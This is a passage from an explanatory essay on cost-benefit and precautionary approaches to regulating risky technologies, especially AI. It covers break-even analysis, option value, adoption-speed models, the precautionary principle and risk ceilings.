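A federal appeals court ordered the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to put its existing use of full-body scanners at airports through public rulemaking, which led to TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). In a comment on the draft, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complained that the agency had relied on anecdotes and classified reports and had not estimated how much scanners reduce the chance of a successful attack, or even done a break-even analysis. The final version included a break-even analysis, which, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, compared the scanners' cost with the number of attacks they would have to avert.

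GAO gives the total cost as $2.146 billion for 2008 to 2017, or about $215 million a year. Suppose a bomb would destroy an airliner with 200 people on board. At a VSL of $9 million, their lives are worth $1.8 billion, so the scanners cover their cost if they prevent one such attack about every eight years. If each attack would also do $20 billion of damage to the economy, preventing about one a century is enough.

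Nobody outside the agency can tell whether the scanners do either. A year without a bombing may mean that the scanners deterred someone, nobody was planning an attack, or the attackers chose a train instead. Harper, Mueller and Stewart, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubted that the machines reliably stop attacks. They also warned that the policy would lead more people to drive, which is more dangerous than flying. Ten extra road deaths a year would add $90 million to the annual cost, and the scanners would then have to prevent an attack every six years.

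Break-even analysis is more helpful when the missing number is a value and not a probability, because people can argue sensibly about a value but can't work out by reflection how often terrorists would have attacked. The Department of Transportation required better rear visibility in cars even though the benefits it could price fell short of the cost. Sunstein (2024) lists the department's reasons: many of the victims are very young children, some drivers kill their own child, and disabled and elderly people have trouble getting out of the way. If such a rule costs $15 million per death averted and the VSL is $9 million, officials have to decide whether these considerations are worth another $6 million per death averted.

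### Waiting for information

A regulator can also put off the decision until there is better evidence. Waiting is most valuable when the harm would be irreversible, because it keeps open the choice not to go ahead. Economists call this benefit option value.

Suppose an AI system would add $5 billion a year to output for 20 years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would kill 2,000 people a year, and once it is in use nobody can withdraw it. Researchers will find out within a year whether it is dangerous. At a VSL of $10 million and without discounting,

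deploy now: 20 × $5 billion − 10% × 20 × 2,000 × $10 million = $60 billion

wait a year, then deploy only if it is safe: 90% × 19 × $5 billion = $85.5 billion

Deploying now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth $25.5 billion more. If the regulator had to choose between deploying now and never deploying, a ban would be best at a VSL above $25 million. If it can also delay deployment by one year, some restriction is best at any VSL above about $3.6 million. If the company could withdraw the system after a year, deploying now would be worth $88.5 billion, which is better than waiting. The threshold would then return to $25 million.

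Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns simply because time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. They assume that the damage is proportional to the technology's capability, because a better language model also writes better disinformation.

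If the new technology starts out suited equally well to every sector, a sector should switch once

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1) × *Q*ₙ ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by producing *Q*ₙ with the new technology instead of *Q*ₒ with the old. On the right, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is how fast it would arrive, and *η* is the chance of being stuck with the technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which equals the output the old technology would have produced, plus damage of *d* times the new technology's output, minus the new technology's output. Dividing by *ρ* − *g*, the discount rate minus a growth rate, gives the present value of a growing stream of future amounts.

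Surprisingly, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly when the damage exceeds the technology's output. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year value, and one that grows by 3.8% a year has a present value of 500 times its first-year value. Faster growth also moves more of the benefits into the distant future, which a short delay hardly affects.

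In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of a disaster at 20%, expect it after 20 years if it is coming, and assume that half of the sectors would be stuck. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. With the same numbers, the formula above implies that no sector should switch for the first 18 years in the slower case or the first nine in the faster one, so faster growth makes adoption start earlier but finish later.

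Those decades shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The two technologies start out equally productive, so waiting sacrifices very little output at first. The model also assumes enormous damage, equal to three times the economy's output. For the United States, which produces about $30 trillion a year, that is equivalent to 9 million deaths a year at $10 million each. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. The model can't handle growth above the discount rate, because the benefits become infinite, so it can't be applied to the 10% annual growth that Jones considered.

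The model also depends on a probability that nobody knows. Acemoglu and Lensman obtained their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI researchers. In the model, this probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. This drop may be too large for a technology that keeps changing, since a safe decade with weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

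The case for some regulation is stronger than the case for the specific dates. Companies bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early, and the most harmful sectors may even adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a government can always improve on this by keeping the technology out of the sectors with the highest potential damage until a set date. Some regulation is therefore always better than none in their model. But they assume that regulation has no administrative cost, and earlier examples showed how much a fixed cost can matter.

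### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that people discover a harm only by using the technology. They then learn nothing by waiting, and the best policy is often to adopt AI faster instead of delaying it.

In Gans's model there are two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each, and if the AI is harmful it also does damage *D*, which is larger than *b*. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the AI. Let *μ* be the probability that it is harmful and *β* the weight on the second period. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worth

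*b* − *μD* + *β*(1 − *μ*)*b*

because the planner withdraws a harmful AI after one period. This is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *β*)*b* ÷ (*D* + *βb*). (Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from the payoff.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 5 and *β* at 0.9, the cut-off is about 32%. Without any learning it would be 20%. Between the two, society expects to lose from the AI in the first period and should adopt it anyway, to find out.

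The next table applies Gans's payoffs to the same numbers, with and without the ability to withdraw.

| Probability that the AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, a partial rollout can be best because it reveals some of the danger without committing the whole economy. The best share of the economy to include drops from about 40% to zero as the probability passes 23%, so a small disagreement about the probability can still change the best policy from a partial rollout to none.

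Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but probably not how millions of lonely teenagers will respond to a chatbot. The argument for learning through use fails for extinction, because nobody would survive to apply the lesson. It could still hold for smaller accidents that give warning of larger ones.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage decision. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm can't achieve the same outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

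*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from time. In its model, a company chooses how fast to scale up a technology that it can't scale back, and it may know more than the regulator while caring less about the harm. The regulator caps the scale-up at the path it would choose on its own information, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. If the company stays below the cap, society benefits, because even a company that cares less about the harm has found a reason for caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result across everything the company might know or want. Among policies with the same worst-case result, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

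A speed limit is a promising alternative to a ban or free release. Its guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the company, but the regulator still needs a starting probability of danger to calculate the limit.

### Acting without a probability

The precautionary principle is an attempt to decide without the probability. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law therefore already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI.

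Druzin and colleagues note that the precautionary principle has spread from pollution to public health and biotechnology, which suggests that it isn't limited to the environment. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked it to states' duty of due diligence, which applies where there are plausible indications of a risk. Many AI researchers think AI could cause human extinction, which would be irreversible. Druzin and colleagues also cite the right to life in human rights treaties, which they read as requiring states to protect people from threats by private companies too. They would make developers prove that their products are safe, since developers know the most about them.

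The law is less settled than this conclusion implies. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which governments may restrict AI but don't have to. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds. Druzin and colleagues would also keep AI products off the market until their potential harms are fully understood. Nobody fully understands today's large models, so applying this standard literally would come close to a ban.

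The legal scholar John McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that the benefits of AI are large and certain, that experts don't agree the danger exists, and that regulators will know more if they wait. His point about benefits is a fair warning about the costs of regulation, which advocates of precaution tend to overlook. But disagreement among experts doesn't show that the probability is low. Suppose a set of rules costs the world $100 billion a year. If 8 billion lives are each valued at the OECD's average of $2.7 million, the rules break even if they lower the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 216,000. McGinnis could argue that no known rule achieves even that, which might be true, but he would need evidence other than the lack of consensus among experts.

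The advice to wait uses the option-value argument again, this time for postponing regulation. The argument holds unless the danger becomes clear too late for governments to act, as it would if the first clear evidence were a system that nobody can switch off.

McGinnis draws on *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because regulating, not regulating and doing something in between all create risks. But in the same book Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these he favours an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", with a large margin of safety and the cheapest measures that achieve it. Druzin and colleagues are right that this supports regulating AI more than it supports McGinnis's position.

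However, the principle gives little guidance on how much to regulate. A government can look for the cheapest way to reach a goal without knowing how ambitious the goal should be, and a margin of safety can cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. Weitzman's dismal theorem doesn't settle how much to regulate either. Regulation may also lead to a catastrophe, if slowing AI means missing the tool that would have stopped a pandemic. The principle is most persuasive for inexpensive measures such as incident reporting and safety tests, when the main objection to them is that nobody has proved the danger.

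### Risk ceilings

Some industries fix a maximum probability of harm and require every product to stay below it. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators set similar ceilings for AI. It compares these ceilings to speed limits, which reflect how many accidents society has decided to tolerate.

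A limit on the failure rate implies a price for a death. Suppose a failure kills 200 people. Tightening the aviation limit from 1 failure in 100 million flying hours to 1 in a billion averts 0.0000018 deaths per hour, which is worth about $26 at the transport department's VSL of $14.2 million. If the extra safety costs more than that per hour, the tighter limit implies a higher VSL than the department's.

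The earlier AI product kills 40 of its 20 million users a year, or 2 in a million. Without the laboratory, the best policy at a VSL of $10 million was no regulation. A ceiling of 1 in a million requires the company to halve the deaths. This costs $347 million a year on the same cost curve, or an average of $17 million per death averted. The last few deaths cost $25 million each to avert. A regulator who imposes this ceiling therefore makes the same choice as one who maximises net benefit with a VSL of $25 million.

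A ceiling on risk may be defensible. It limits each person's risk, however expensive that is, and protects the users of a small product as much as the users of a large one. People who object to trading some lives against other people's income may prefer a ceiling for that reason.

Ceilings can also be too lax. If the product's risk were already 0.9 in a million, it would comply, even if a $5 million repair could prevent half of its 18 annual deaths. At $10 million per life, preventing those nine deaths is worth $90 million. Harper and colleagues used a ceiling to argue for less regulation, claiming that the risk of dying in a terrorist attack on a flight was already acceptably low by the standards TSA applies to other dangers. A regulator could avoid this problem by enforcing the ceiling and also requiring any further measure that passes the VSL test.

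In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe that AI companies don't seem to use ceilings of this kind. Companies judge whether a model is too dangerous to release by what it can do, such as help with a cyberattack, rather than by the probability of harm. The figure of 50 casualties in California's SB 53 isn't a ceiling either, because it describes the size of a disaster but not the maximum acceptable probability of one. Koessler and co-authors suggest that a risk threshold could inform release decisions directly, or indirectly by helping companies decide which capabilities are too dangerous. The indirect route seems more realistic while estimates of risk are so poor.

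Levy and Perl propose a more ambitious scheme, in which a public authority first sets the tolerated failure rate and the conditions in which the system has to work. The developer then tests the system on many slightly altered inputs and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if that limit is below the tolerated rate. Testers don't need access to the model's internal workings. The worked example is a camera system for automatic emergency braking, which has to keep recognising pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Its tolerated rate is one failure in a billion hours.

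Proving that the system meets this ceiling would be very hard. Levy and Perl use a standard statistical inequality to calculate how many samples a test needs. An error margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2 quintillion samples. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 requires only about 2 million, so the method looks practical for moderate risks. But the method covers only random disturbances of the kinds the authority listed in advance, so it excludes deliberate attacks and unfamiliar situations, which are central to most fears about catastrophic AI.

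A system can also drift above its ceiling after release, as its software and uses change. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continuously and adjusting the system to keep the risk within a budget. They define risk as expected harm, so somebody has to choose how much each kind of harm counts. If the budget covers both deaths and financial losses, that choice still sets a price on a death.

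No test can show that the probability of extinction is below a ceiling of, say, 1 in a million a year, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers can't release anything that might plausibly be dangerous if they must show that they are below the ceiling, but the government can't stop them if it must show that they are above it.
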